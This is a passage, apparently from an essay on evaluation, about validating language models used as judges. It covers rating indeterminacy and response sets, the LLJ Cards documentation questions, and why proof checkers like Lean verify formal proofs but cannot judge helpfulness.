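Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call this *rating indeterminacy*. Most studies make raters choose one label per item (*forced choice*). Guerdan and colleagues would let them mark every label they consider reasonable (a *response set*). Suppose 100 people rate two comments, and anyone who finds both labels reasonable picks one at random:

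| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Forced choice: "toxic" | Response set includes "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Comment B | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

People are sharply divided over whether comment A is toxic, while everyone finds comment B ambiguous. When 100 people must choose "toxic" or "not toxic", both comments get the same even split, so no analysis of those choices could distinguish the two cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove the general version of this result. All 100 people accept "not toxic" as an answer for comment B, but a conventional validation study would credit a judge that gave this answer with 50% agreement.

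Forced choice does the most harm when people and judges resolve doubts differently. If people tend to choose "toxic" when torn and a judge tends to choose "not toxic", they will often disagree even if they see the comments the same way. A developer might then reject that judge in favor of one that has worse judgment but resolves doubts as the raters do. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tests nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets.

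Another remedy, which needs fewer ratings, is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both labels seem reasonable. In simulations from the earlier version, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three without it.

According to *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024), variation between raters can be either a meaningful signal or an error, so disagreement doesn't always mean that several answers are right. Asking the same raters again, with more time, helps to distinguish the two. A rater who changes their answer probably made a mistake one of the times. If two raters disagree and both repeat their answers, they probably interpret the question differently. But if raters keep disagreeing about a chemistry question, that shows only that at least one of them is wrong.

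When raters really disagree, the developer has to decide what to measure. The developer could choose the opinion of a named group, such as the product's users, and verify a judge by surveying enough of them. Or the developer could define "toxic" more narrowly until raters agree, although the narrower definition may leave out part of what people cared about. *Measurement in Science* describes an argument by Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt that some concepts, such as poverty, have too many aspects to measure on a single scale. "Helpfulness" may well be another such concept.

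### LLJ Cards

Decisions like these often go unrecorded. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, offer 45 questions for people who use language models as judges, grouped on five cards:

- *Context* covers where the results will be used, who will read them and which groups the task affects.
- *Evaluation criteria* covers what the judge is meant to measure, what the criteria miss, whose values they reflect and whether anyone should measure the concept at all.
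- *Prototyping* covers which models and prompts the team tried, whether the trial included hard cases and when the team decided to stop adjusting.
- *Pipeline* covers the model's version and date of access, the full prompt, the cost and how the final score is calculated.
- *Evaluation* covers how the team tested the judge, the limits of those tests and what harm a wrong result could do.

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score in a particular context, so a judge's successful use in an earlier study does not validate it for a new one. This is consistent with the large differences in judges' error rates between tasks. They also say that correlation with a reference shows only one aspect of validity.

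The cards disclose a team's assumptions but don't test them. A team could answer every question honestly and still have a judge with a J near zero, because the cards set no minimum for any result. The paper also doesn't test whether teams that use the cards make fewer mistakes. The cards may be most useful to later researchers, who need the model version and the prompt to repeat a judge's evaluation.

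### Proof checkers

The regress is much less troublesome for formal proofs. In the language Lean, a proof is a file in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. The rules define exactly what the kernel must check. Each step is simple enough for a person to check by hand, and programmers can write a second checker from scratch and run it on the same file.

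Mathematicians can therefore verify a proof that is too long for anyone to read. They don't need to trust the person or AI that wrote it, or find a better mathematician, because the checks don't depend on how the author found the proof.

A proof checker establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people have to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intend. If a file about prime numbers defined "prime" wrongly, a flawless proof would not prove the intended theorem. In a long proof, the statement and the definitions behind it are usually far shorter than the rest, so people can read them. A checker also can't show that the axioms are free of contradiction, and a correct proof may still explain little about why the result is true.

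Verification therefore still ends in human judgment, but people only have to judge a short text with a precise meaning. Software developers can get the same assurance for properties they can state exactly, such as that a program never reads outside its memory. A proof of that property doesn't show that the program does what its users want. Nobody has defined a helpful answer as exactly, so a proof checker can't replace the judge of helpfulness.
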